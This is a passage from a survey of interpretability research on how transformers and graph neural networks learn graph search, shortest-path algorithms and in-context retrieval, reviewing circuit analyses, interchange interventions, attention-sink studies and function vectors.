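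The model works backwards from the goal. A node can have two children but only one parent, so moving up the tree involves no choices. The first layer copies each link's source onto its target. In each later layer, a *deduction head* can find the link that ends at the current node and copy its source. This moves the search up one level, so five such layers can climb five links.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. If the head passes on only that node, the replacement should not reduce performance. The model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five links. The test is demanding because the replacement changes everything about the tree that should not matter under the proposed mechanism.

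For longer paths, the model stores partial climbs from other nodes at token positions that hold nothing else it needs, and later joins them. Replacing the contents of those positions had no effect on performance for paths of up to four links and very little at five, but substantially reduced performance on longer paths. The model supplements this exact algorithm with a fallback guess for hard cases, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own.

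Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used larger, more varied graphs with one-way links and no loops. Their models had to name the next node on a path to a goal. Random graphs usually require looking only one or two steps ahead, and a six-layer model trained on them did poorly on longer searches. The researchers then built a training set in which every search length was equally common and simple shortcuts did not help. Trained on this set, a model of the same design was nearly perfect on all their test sets. When they limited training to searches of up to 12 steps, the model could search 13 or 14 steps ahead but no further.

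In the successful models, each node's vector records which nodes it can reach or which nodes can reach it. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can double with each layer, as in the construction by Sanford and colleagues. Saparov and colleagues traced the important attention links for 2,000 inputs and found this procedure in almost all the cases they examined from trained models, but not in an untrained model.

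Larger graphs made the procedure much harder to learn. With eight layers and 236 million training examples, the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, bigger models reached a partial solution sooner but showed no clear advantage in reaching the full one. Letting the model write out a depth-first search reduced the number of layers it needed, but larger graphs remained difficult. Eight rounds of doubling can cover 256 steps, so a shortage of layers seems an unlikely cause. The experiments trace the difficulty to training but do not identify its cause.

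Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain a related failure. Their models had to decide which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected. Two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 nodes were almost perfect on new graphs of that type, but scored nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. The models were deep enough for these chains, which are nine links long. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can connect nodes up to $3^L$ links apart, which is nine links for two layers.

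They also showed that, if training treats all node labels alike, the learned weights split into a part that follows links and a part that predicts a connection whenever both nodes have many links. Training graphs with paths longer than $3^L$ strengthen the second part, because the network cannot solve them by following links. Training only on graphs with shorter paths led both simplified and standard transformers to learn the exact algorithm.

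This does not fully explain the results of Saparov and colleagues, whose models appear to have had more layers than they needed and whose data already made shortcuts unhelpful. The shape of the graph may matter too. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids and poor generalisation on disconnected chains.

A different training schedule might help. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an idealised model trained on trees of depth one and then depth two can learn a depth-first search that works on trees of any depth. If the model trains only on trees of depth one, its success rate falls exponentially as trees get deeper. The proof freezes most of the weights in the second stage, and Ma and Sojoudi also hold the first layer fixed in their proof about learning. Neither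 result shows that ordinary training of all the weights at once would succeed on the larger graphs.

### When the expected algorithm is not the one in use

Knowing a correct algorithm can also mislead researchers, because a network may contain its intermediate results without using them. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to report one digit of a number N written in base B, where D gives the digit's position, counting from zero on the right. The answer is

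$$\left\lfloor N/B^D\right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, 180 in base 7 is 345, so the digit at position 1 is 4. The formula divides 180 by 7, drops the fraction to get 25, and takes the remainder when 25 is divided by 7, which is 4.

Three trained models averaged 99.83% accuracy on unseen combinations of number and base. Linear probes at the token for D recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variation in the quotient. This looks like good evidence that the models calculate the answer using the formula.

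Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from the D token with the corresponding information from another prompt. If the answer positions got the quotient this way, changing N or B in the other prompt should have changed the answer, but it never did. Changing D switched the output to the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer positions therefore read only the requested position from the D token, even though the probes had found much more information there.

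A search for the attention links that mattered most found largely separate routes for N, B and D, which met only near the output. A reduced network that kept about a fifth of the possible links, counted layer by layer, still scored 93%. Darade and Thorat did not work out the final calculation, so the models might use the formula in some other form at the output. Relying on probes alone would still have placed the calculation in the wrong part of the network. Probes could also read some of the intermediate results before training, which is another reason to give successful probes less weight than interventions.

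### From clean tasks to ordinary text

The mechanisms in these models are clean in large part because of how the tasks were designed. Wu and colleagues report that their early, simpler datasets let models succeed through shortcuts, so they changed the sampling until shortcuts no longer worked. Saparov and colleagues built their balanced graphs for the same reason. Brinkmann and colleagues used different tokens for a node at the start of a link and at its end, which removes an ambiguity that words in ordinary text often have. They also analysed only lists that ran from the leaves to the root, although the training lists were in random order. These experiments show that transformers can learn structured retrieval when the task requires it, but they give little evidence of how often ordinary text requires it.

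Saparov and colleagues brought the task closer to natural language by rewriting each link as a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". Training followed much the same course, and larger problems were again harder, which suggests that the result does not depend on symbolic notation. But the sentences had a fixed form and invented nouns, so the model could not use the word associations that make surface completion effective in real text.

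The results on data diversity could support either expectation about large models. Ordinary text contains far more patterns than a network can memorise, which should favour circuits that work from the context. But it also repeats some phrases and facts often, which should favour memorising them. A large language model could therefore retrieve rare material from the context and rely on its weights for common material. Gibson and colleagues did not test such a mixture, so this remains a prediction.

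Large models seem more likely to share these small models' mix of shortcuts and general mechanisms than any particular circuit. Wu's and Brinkmann's models both exceeded 99% accuracy but kept simple rules that their tasks were meant to discourage, and ordinary text offers many more shortcuts. Averaging over all prompts can hide this mix. Wu and colleagues isolated the heads that follow variable chains only after excluding programs whose answers were on the first two lines, where a shortcut might have been enough.

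## Circuits and attention patterns in graph networks

Many graph networks, unlike the transformers described so far, send messages only along links given in the input. This fixes part of the routing, which makes it easier to find out what the trained weights contribute.

### Shortest paths one link at a time

Dynamic programming solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller problems of the same kind. The Bellman-Ford algorithm uses it to find the shortest distance from a source to every node in a graph. If each neighbour of node v already has its best distance using at most k links, then v's best distance using at most k + 1 links is

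$$d_v^{(k+1)}=\min_{u\in\mathcal N(v)}\left\{d_u^{(k)}+w_{uv}\right\}$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the length of the link between u and v. The node v also counts as its own neighbour, with a link of length zero, so it can keep its current distance.

Suppose the source S links to A with length 4 and to B with length 1, B links to A with length 2, and A links to C with length 3. The source starts at 0, and every other node starts at 1,000, a large number that stands for "not reached".

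| Step | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

At step 2, A finds the shorter route through B, and at step 3 that improvement reaches C. One layer of a message-passing network that combines messages by taking their minimum has almost the same form:

$$h_v^{(\ell+1)}=f_{\text{up}}\left(h_v^{(\ell)},\ \min_{u\in\mathcal N(v)}f_{\text{agg}}\left(h_u^{(\ell)},w_{uv}\right)\right)$$

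The functions $f_{\text{agg}}$ and $f_{\text{up}}$ are small feed-forward networks. To reproduce Bellman-Ford, $f_{\text{agg}}$ has to learn to add two numbers and $f_{\text{up}}$ has to pass on the result. The designer builds in the rest, including the minimum, the restriction to neighbours, and the use of the same two functions at every node.

A network of this form could still fit its training graphs in some other way. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved that one kind of training objective rules this out. It adds a penalty for every non-zero parameter to the prediction error and uses a small, specially chosen set of training graphs. For a network with L layers whose inner functions have m layers each, K steps of Bellman-Ford need

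$$mL+mK+K$$

non-zero parameters. With two of each, that makes 10. In each layer of the network, the update function needs two weights, one for each of its own layers. The aggregation function needs three, because its first layer must read both a distance and a link length.

The proof shows that no network with fewer non-zero parameters can fit the chosen graphs, and that the non-zero parameters must take values that reproduce the algorithm. Their scale can vary, since the first layer can multiply every distance by a constant if the second divides by it. The guarantee covers graphs of any size and weakens gradually as the loss rises. With 100 reachable nodes in the training set and a suitable penalty, a loss within 0.0001 of the minimum ensures that every distance is correct to within 1%.

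The theorem does not show that training reaches such a low loss. Gradient descent cannot directly minimise a count of non-zero parameters, so Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values (an L1 penalty). The two-layer network then reached a test error of 0.006, compared with 0.288 without the penalty. Each trained network computes two steps, so they also ran it three times in succession to take six. On graphs of 1,000 nodes, the error was 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it. The penalised network could be reused as part of a longer computation, while the unpenalised network's procedure was only roughly right and lost accuracy when repeated.

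### A ten-edge circuit

In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) searched a network of this kind for the connections between individual neurons that carry out its computation. They repeated the training set-up of Nerem and colleagues, with training graphs of at most six nodes and test graphs of up to 200. The network has 18,240 connections between neurons, which they call edges (these are different from the links of the input graph).

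He and colleagues used *attribution patching* to estimate the effects of all the edges together, because removing them one at a time would take a separate run for each. They ran the network on a graph and on a corrupted copy in which every link had length zero and the source had swapped starting values with the other nodes. An edge's score is the change in the activation it carries multiplied by the gradient of the loss, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change at that point. They averaged the scores over nodes and graphs, then added the highest-scoring edges to the circuit, each as part of a complete path from input to output.

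These scores are approximations, so the main evidence comes from running the selected edges alone and then removing them. The circuit had 10 edges, the number the theorem predicts. Alone, it had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly lower than the whole network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit from the network raised the loss to about 21,870. The loss measures error relative to the network's own output, so it becomes very large when outputs fall close to zero. The exact figure therefore shows little more than that the network had stopped working.

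This was an easy case for the search method. Ranking the edges by the size of their weights found the same circuit, presumably because the penalty had left few large weights elsewhere. The agreement with the theorem is more informative, because the prediction of 10 came before the search and did not depend on it. Networks trained from other random starting weights produced circuits that did the same thing with different neurons.

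The network solved the task before the circuit shrank to this size. After about 1,000 passes through the training data, the whole network already worked on large graphs, but He and colleagues needed 73 edges to match its performance. They needed 31 after 2,000 passes, and the final circuit had appeared by 3,000. The edges that disappeared had been part of the working computation, and the penalty gradually concentrated the same computation in fewer neurons. In small transformers, by contrast, Gibson and colleagues found that a memorising circuit and a general one developed side by side and competed.

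A variant shows what happens when the designer supplies less. If nodes do not count as their own neighbours, the minimum no longer includes a node's current distance, and the network has to learn that comparison itself. He and colleagues found a 17-edge circuit that uses the identity

$$\min(a,b)=a-\text{ReLU}(a-b)$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a neighbour offers a distance of 7 and the node already has 5, the result is 7 − 2 = 5. If the neighbour offers 4, the result is 4 − 0 = 4. The smallest circuit appeared only after about 18,000 passes.

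### Reading reachability off the distance

In a second experiment, He and colleagues trained one network to report both the shortest distances and whether each node was reachable from the source within two steps. The standard method for the reachability task is breadth-first search, which marks the source, then its neighbours, then their neighbours. To support this search, they gave each node a second input, equal to 1 for the source and 0 for every other node.

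The network scored 1.00 on reachability in the test set. Its circuit, however, had only 11 of the 18,432 edges and was almost identical to the circuit for distances. The reachability output was

$$-0.2927\,z+2.6463$$

where z is the network's internal value for the shortest distance. The output is positive, meaning "reachable", when z is below about 9.04. The circuit did not perform a separate search. It classified near nodes as reachable and far ones as unreachable.

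The rule works because a node that cannot be reached in two steps keeps the placeholder value of 1,000, which is larger than the length of any path in the graph. Any cut-off between the longest path and the placeholder therefore gives the right answer. But the learned cut-off is fixed at 9.04. If the links were long enough to push z above that value for a node two links away, the formula would label the node unreachable, whereas breadth-first search ignores link lengths.

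The 300 test graphs did not reveal this because a short distance and reachability coincided in all of them. They included small cycles, trees, random graphs and fully connected graphs of up to 200 nodes, many far larger than anything in training. A better test would vary distance and reachability independently. For example, an experimenter could move the 1 in the reachability input to another node and leave the distance inputs unchanged. A breadth-first search would then start from the new node, while the distance rule would give the same answers as before.

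The circuit explains most, but not all, of the network's behaviour. When He and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell to 0.8198, exactly the score from calling every test node reachable. The circuit alone scored 0.9831, so it accounts for about 91% of the network's improvement over that constant answer, and the rest of the network must supply the remainder.

This is also a clear case of reuse, since one computation serves two outputs. The penalty on weights probably encouraged it, because the distance rule needed only one more edge, while a separate search would have needed several more non-zero weights. A network can therefore share a component between tasks because the tasks are related or because one answer could substitute for the other in the training data, and finding the shared component does not show which explanation is correct.

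### Seven algorithms in one network

He and colleagues then studied a network trained on seven graph tasks. Each task has its own input and output layers, but all seven share a two-layer message-passing network, which runs repeatedly until the task is finished. The training graphs had 4 to 16 nodes. The table gives accuracy on new graphs of 16 nodes and test graphs of 80 nodes.

| Task | 16 nodes | 80 nodes |
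|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Depth-first search | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Dijkstra's algorithm (shortest paths) | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| Bellman-Ford (shortest paths) | 93.8% | 82.6% |
| Prim's algorithm (cheapest set of links joining all nodes) | 81.2% | 48.2% |
| Articulation points (nodes whose removal splits the graph) | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Bridges (links whose removal splits the graph) | 78.7% | 88.2% |

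For each task, they looked for a circuit in the shared part, which has 99,712 edges. They compared circuits that each used less than 1% of those edges, and measured overlap as the total size of the weights that two circuits had in common. The circuits for Dijkstra, Bellman-Ford and Prim overlapped strongly, as did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. One would expect this grouping because the first three tasks depend on the lengths of links, and the standard methods for articulation points and bridges build on depth-first search.

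Part of the overlap follows from the choice of tasks. Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford have the same inputs and target output here, the previous node on each shortest path, so separating them would give a network little benefit. The overlap with Prim's algorithm is more interesting because the correct answer differs. But on large graphs the network gets fewer than half of the answers right for Prim's algorithm and barely a third for depth-first search, so what these tasks share is not a set of correct general algorithms.

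The comparison also counts shared connections without testing whether they do the same job in each task. A more direct test of reuse would be to remove the circuit for Dijkstra's algorithm and measure how much performance on Prim's falls, with breadth-first search as a control. The overlap is consistent with shared parts, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the circuits in the first two experiments.

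### Attention Graphs

The networks above combine messages by a minimum or a maximum. A graph transformer instead uses attention, whose weights show how much each node draws from every other node. El and colleagues try to infer a network's method from these weights, across four designs that range from fixed weights over neighbours to unrestricted attention. They average the attention matrices of the heads within each layer and multiply the results across layers to get a map of information flow, which they call an *Attention Graph*. If node i puts a weight of 0.5 on j in the second layer, and j puts 0.4 on k in the first, that route contributes 0.2 to the link from k to i.

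El and colleagues applied it to seven datasets in which the network must classify nodes. Two are citation networks of scientific papers, two are sets of linked Wikipedia articles, and three are sets of university web pages. The models had one or two layers with one or two heads each. To compare attention with the input graph, they kept only the strongest attention links, about as many as the graph had real links, and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of kept links that are real with the share of real links that were kept.

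The score was below 4% on every dataset with unrestricted attention and ranged from 28% to 86% with a bonus for nearby nodes. The low scores are close to chance. On Cora, which has 2,708 papers, choosing the same number of links at random would score about 0.14%, and the four unrestricted models scored between 0.13% and 0.38%.

This result is less surprising given how El and colleagues define the unrestricted design. It receives the words on each page but no mask or bias based on the links, so it could recover the graph only as far as the words predict it. Dense attention can follow links if they are in the input. When Ye and colleagues gave each node its row of the table of links, their transformers learned to trace connections if the training data suited the task. The other design's high scores also partly reflect a preference its designers built in.

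Ignoring the graph lowered accuracy only where the links were informative. On Cora, where 81% of links join papers on the same topic, unrestricted attention reached an accuracy of 0.69, while the other designs reached 0.84 to 0.87. On the Cornell web pages, where only 13% of links join pages of the same class, unrestricted attention was the most accurate design, at 0.69 to 0.72.

In the unrestricted models, a few nodes also received strong attention from all the others. El and colleagues call these *reference nodes* and suggest that the models classify a node by comparing it with them. In the models with a distance bonus, each node often attended mainly to itself. The two designs reached similar accuracy on several datasets, but El and colleagues conclude that they use different algorithms.

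The attention maps alone cannot support that conclusion, because they leave out much of what determines the output. A head's effect depends on the values it carries as well as its weights. If one head attends entirely to node X and another entirely to node Y, averaging their weights gives each node 0.5, even if the first head's values are close to zero and X contributes almost nothing. Multiplying the maps across layers assumes that the second layer uses the first layer's output, although the two may use different subspaces. The product also omits the residual stream, which carries each node's own vector past the attention heads. El and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss non-linear effects between layers and oversimplify by merging heads.

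Both designs might classify a web page mostly from its own words, carried through the residual stream, with attention adding little to the results. If every node attended to the same reference nodes in the same proportions, each would receive the same message, and that message alone could not be used to distinguish them. El and colleagues removed no heads or nodes, so we cannot tell from their evidence whether this explanation or theirs is correct.

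### Removing heads and heavily attended nodes

Two later studies of graph transformers did intervene. In *DARTS-GT*, Chakraborty and Minary (2025) set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much the error on each graph rose. They say that methods that trace attention flow are correlational, and give an example in which an attention pattern's appearance was a poor guide to its importance.

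The example is a peptide represented as a graph of 209 nodes. In GraphGPS, which combines attention with message passing, removing a head that concentrated on very few nodes raised the error by 0.317, while removing one that spread its attention widely raised it by 0.113. In a standard graph transformer, removing a widely spread head raised the error more (0.262) than removing a concentrated one (0.188). Chakraborty and Minary chose this graph to illustrate the mismatch, so it shows that the mismatch can occur but not how common it is.

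Chakraborty and Minary also compared heads across whole datasets. For each graph, they took the few heads whose removal did the most harm and measured the overlap between the 10% of nodes that each attended to most. On the peptide data, the typical overlap was between 0.067 and 0.129, depending on the model, where 1 would mean identical sets and two random sets would score about 0.05. The most important heads therefore attended to largely different nodes, and averaging them would blend their attention patterns. The overlap was much higher, above 0.5, in models for small molecules that restricted attention to neighbours. In both cases, Chakraborty and Minary ablated only the heads and still used attention to identify the important nodes.

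Language models often direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern known as an *attention sink*. Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, looked for the same pattern in networks that predict a property of molecules with about 23 atoms. A node counted as a sink for a head if it received more than 30% of the head's attention, about seven times an equal share.

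He then removed all attention to the most-attended node and divided the resulting error by the error from doing the same to a random node. In models that score attention by a dot product, as standard transformers do, this ratio was between 1.00 and 1.22, so the most-attended node mattered little more than a random one. In GRIT, a graph transformer with a different scoring function, sinks were rare but the ratio was 2.06, with a wide margin of error (±0.79).

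The scoring function was the main cause of the sinks. Replacing only GRIT's scoring function with a dot product raised the sink rate, the largest share of heads with the same sink, from 0.09 to 0.68. The change also made the model much less accurate, so Bismuth compared two versions that had no information about the molecules' bonds and made nearly equal errors. The dot-product version still had the higher rate, 0.53 against 0.21. A dot product grows in proportion to the length of the attended node's vector, so a node with a long vector can attract attention whatever it contains. Doubling the length of one node's vector made that node a sink in up to 38.8% of heads with dot-product scoring, but in at most 0.2% with GRIT's function.

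El and colleagues used dot-product attention in their unrestricted models, so their reference nodes may be sinks of this kind, with little influence on the classification. The two settings differ too much to tell. Bismuth's networks had ten layers and predicted one number for each small molecule, while El's networks had one or two layers and labelled every node in a graph of up to 5,201 nodes. Removing attention to the reference nodes in El's networks, and to randomly chosen nodes for comparison, would test the original hypothesis directly. If the networks do classify by comparison with the references, removing attention to the references should reduce accuracy much more than removing attention to random nodes.

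## Exchanging the question between two prompts

Unlike most of the networks described so far, language models trained on ordinary text have no known algorithm to check them against. Researchers can still test whether such a model keeps a question separate from the text it refers to. If it does, moving the question from one prompt into a run on another should make the model answer the first prompt's question about the second prompt's text. Variengien and Winsor (2025) tried this in *Look Before You Leap* on 18 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

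### Stories as tables, questions as queries

Variengien and Winsor built ORION, a collection of 15 datasets in six domains: questions about stories, translation, factual recall, variable binding, induction and computer code. In a variable-binding prompt, for example, the model has to recall how many of a person's pencils are green. Every prompt contains a context and a request. They describe the context as a table and the request as a simple database query. A story about a vet called Christopher in Valencia becomes

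| Name | Role |
|---|---|
| Valencia | City |
| Christopher | Main character |
| veterinarian | Character's job |

and "What is the city of the story?" becomes

$$\text{SELECT Name FROM Context WHERE Role = City}$$

Every request in a dataset makes sense for every context in that dataset, and each combination has exactly one correct answer, which is a single token. If one prompt has request $R_1$ and context $C_1$, and another has $R_2$ and $C_2$, then $R_1(C_2)$ is the correct answer to the first request in the second context. An existing set of facts did not meet this condition because some combinations, such as asking for the capital city of a famous person, have no answer, so Variengien and Winsor made their own.

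### One exchange, layer by layer

Suppose the first prompt contains the Valencia story and asks for the city. The second contains a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. An interchange intervention copies the last token's residual stream at some layer from a run on the first prompt into a run on the second. Later layers can still attend to every word about Bob and Paris.

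In Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the result depends on the layer. The table uses this example to show the average results of 100 such exchanges.

| Layer of the exchange | Answer | Likely content of the moved vector |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob | Nothing yet that affects the answer |
| 15 and 16 | Paris | The question, but not its answer |
| After 27 | Valencia | The first prompt's answer |

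At layers 15 and 16, the model answered $R_1(C_2)$, here "Paris", as often as it answers an ordinary prompt correctly. This result is informative because "Paris" is the answer to neither original prompt. A vector that already held the first prompt's answer would have produced "Valencia", and one that held no question would have left the second prompt's answer, "Bob", unchanged. The exchange therefore changed the address without changing the stored items, as structured retrieval requires.

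The effect went from nothing at layer 14 to its full size at layer 15, but the model may have worked out the question before layer 15. As *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) points out, replacing the whole residual vector also replaces everything that earlier layers put there, so the method cannot locate where a computation first happened. Variengien and Winsor think that much of this computation happens at the question's tokens, and that attention then copies the result to the last position.

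*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a model that answers questions about images, and its results are consistent with this account. Exchanging the vector at a word that names a shape transferred the request. Exchanging the vector at a later colon transferred a pointer to the answer in layers 23 to 29, and the answer's letter from layer 30 onward.

### Across tasks and models

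Variengien and Winsor studied 106 model-task pairs, all with an ordinary accuracy above 70%. In 98 of them, after the best exchange, the model assigned $R_1(C_2)$ at least 70% of the probability it normally assigns to a correct answer. The effect appeared in every model, from the smallest version of GPT-2 to Llama 2 70B. It also held when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other.

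The exception is abstract induction in large models. These prompts list pairs of random strings, such as "etmNX:TzgIS", several times and end with the first half of one pair. The model has to bring that half to the last position and find the string paired with it earlier. Variengien and Winsor suggest that large models have enough heads to do both jobs several times in parallel, at overlapping layers, so no single layer separates the two jobs. They did not test this explanation.

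The story results could have a simpler explanation. If a story has only one city, a model can answer by copying any city name in the text, which requires a category but no binding. The translation and pencil tasks are harder to explain this way because the candidates in each task all belong to one category. They are surnames in the translation task, where the model must choose the one from the matching sentence, and numbers in the pencil task. The exchange also worked on these tasks in the models that could do them, so we treat them as stronger evidence of structured retrieval than the stories.

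Variengien and Winsor also used the exchange to undo distractions. They added text to the stories to make models name the wrong city, and Pythia-12b's accuracy fell to 15.5%. Inserting the vector from a single clean prompt with the same question raised it to 97.5%. For Pythia-410m, with a different distraction, accuracy rose from 0% to 70.5%. The added text had apparently displaced the request without impairing the model's access to the story.

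### Different heads for different cities

The separation between layers suggests that the later layers might contain a retrieval module. Variengien and Winsor looked for one in Pythia-2.8b and did not find it.

They measured how much each attention head and feed-forward network contributes directly to the answer. For each component, they replaced only what it sends straight to the output with the value from a prompt that asks a different question, and recorded how much the correct answer's score changed relative to those of other possible answers. For each prompt, they listed the components responsible for more than 3% of the total effect.

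The lists for different prompts overlapped by only 18% on average. Noise in the method explains little of this, because repeated measurements on the same prompts overlapped by 73% to 83%. The type of question doesn't explain it either. The lists for prompts that all asked for the city overlapped by 23%, and the highest overlap for any question was 56%, for the time of day. Some heads attended to the city but contributed to the answer only when it had one particular name, such as "Cusco" for one head and "Valencia" for another.

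The exchange seems to engage the model's normal mechanisms. Variengien and Winsor compared exchanged runs with ordinary prompts that contained the same story and the moved question. After the exchange, the attention heads' contributions were about 11% weaker and the feed-forward networks' about 5% stronger. When they copied only the attention patterns over the story from the ordinary prompts, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.14, compared with 0.69 after the full exchange, so directing the heads to the right words was not enough by itself. Most of the shortfall came from the feed-forward networks, which seem to depend on the request as well.

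This analysis covers one model and one task, and Variengien and Winsor call it preliminary. It also counts only direct contributions, so the lists might omit a head that selects the city on every prompt but passes it to other components that write the answer.

### How layers can divide the work when heads do not

The two findings are compatible because the exchange acts on everything after a given layer at once. A model could have one head that copies "Cusco", a second that copies "Valencia" and a third that copies all other cities, with all three reading the request from the last position. Replacing the request there would redirect all three, so the exchange would work for every story, just as it would with a single general retriever. Removing the first head, however, would damage only the answers about Cusco.

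Such a model has separable stages and a shared format for requests, but it does not use the same part for every retrieval. The exchange is therefore good evidence for the shared format but gives almost no evidence about how many mechanisms read requests in that format.

Some requests use the same heads for many items. Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, gave Llama-70B lists of objects followed by an instruction such as "find the fruit". They identified 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total, whose queries at the end of the prompt encode what to look for. They took these queries from a prompt about fruit and inserted them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from another list. In 86% of cases, the model then ranked the fruit in the new list above the other items.

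The same 79 heads worked almost as well for finding people by profession (84%), less well by nationality (50%) and hardly at all for finding rhymes (4%). Cutting these heads off from the list and the instruction reduced accuracy on the original task from 100% to 22.5%, while cutting off 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. These results are much better evidence of reuse than exchanging whole residual vectors, but they do not extend to every task with lists. When Sharma and colleagues cut off the heads they had identified for counting, accuracy was still 89.8%.

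The findings on filter heads and city-specific heads are compatible. Sharma and colleagues looked for heads that choose an item across many prompts, while Variengien and Winsor listed the components that write each answer. A model could use shared heads to choose an item and specialised components to write it, but neither study measured both in the same model.

Even the filter heads depend on the order of the prompt. Moving their queries had almost no effect when the instruction came before the list. Sharma and colleagues propose that, in this order, the model checks each item as it reads it and marks those that match, so the last token only has to find the mark. To test this, they planted the mark on an item that answered neither prompt's question. When they also exchanged the vectors at the end of the prompt, in early to middle layers, the model chose the marked item.

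This result is in tension with ORION, where the exchange worked even when the question came before the story. If a mark left by the second prompt's own question had determined the answer, inserting a new request at the last token should have changed nothing. The models and tasks differ, though, and a model may use both methods at once. Sharma and colleagues found that the filter heads still carried some information about the instruction when it came first.

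### Requests conveyed by examples

A prompt can also convey a request without stating it. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model may answer "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether models form a single vector from such examples that represents the task. They ended the list of examples with an irrelevant word, "Plum", and saved the middle-layer vector at the final arrow. They then inserted this *task vector* into a run on "Corn →" with no examples. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this method kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with the examples. With neither the examples nor the vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

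A task vector can also override the examples in a prompt. When the examples gave the last item in a list as the answer, inserting the vector for "first item" made the model give the first item 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to particular heads:

1. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrated one task, such as giving antonyms.
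2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and inserted one head's average at a time to see how far it restored the right answer.
3. They took the heads with the largest effects over all tasks and added up their average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's *function vector*.

In GPT-J, adding a function vector built from ten of the model's 448 heads raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt contained no examples. In Llama 2 70B, a vector built from 100 heads raised it from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. With the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", it raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%.

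A function vector might only favour certain words, such as the names of capitals, which would be close to surface completion. Todd and colleagues tested this by building substitute vectors that favoured the same top 100 words. With the substitutes, accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%, so the original vector must do more than favour those words. Accuracy on capitals fell only from 83.2% to 58.1%, so the favoured words may account for much of that vector's effect.

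Adding the vectors in late layers had little effect, which suggests that they trigger later computation rather than contain the answer. Some of the vectors could also be combined arithmetically. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "capital of the first country in a list", added the one for "last item" and subtracted the one for "first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% from ten examples. The same method reached only 6% for translating the last word into French, compared with 45% from examples.

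Together with ORION, these experiments are good evidence that a request has a representation that researchers can move between prompts. They are weaker evidence about retrieval from a text, because the answer to "France →" comes from the model's weights.

### How portable the vectors are

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 12 tasks on six models and found that function vectors worked best where the model already did well without examples, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. The vectors redirect abilities the model already has. Their content is uncertain. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, which would make it less abstract than a rule.

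*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for the same concept in different formats. If a vector represented "antonym" in general, it should be similar whether the examples were open questions or multiple choice. In four models, the two vectors were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost no direction in common.

The format also affected the output. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B completed "salty →" after a mixture of antonyms and French translations. A function vector from English antonyms raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French antonyms made the beginnings of French words more likely, and one from multiple-choice antonyms raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Todd and colleagues had found that their vectors still worked when the template changed, but their templates differed mainly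 in labels and punctuation.

Opiełka and colleagues then selected heads whose outputs were similar for prompts with the same concept, even when the format differed. Vectors built from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases. In each model, the top five of these heads did not overlap with the five heads that had the largest causal effects. The new vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the concept, so they could strengthen a request already in the prompt but not introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether these heads supply information to the function-vector heads or belong to a separate backup circuit.

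## How language models retrieve entities bound together in a text

Moving a question between prompts can show that a model applies it to the new text, but not how the model finds the right item there. To answer "Who loves pie?" when the prompt says that Ann loves pie, the model needs a binding between Ann and pie. That pairing exists only in the prompt, so the model has to record it in its activations rather than its weights.

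### Binding identifiers

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model attaches the same abstract label, a *binding identifier*, to both members of a pair, so the vectors at "Alice" and "France" carry one label and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" carry another. To answer a question about Bob, the model would retrieve the country with Bob's label.

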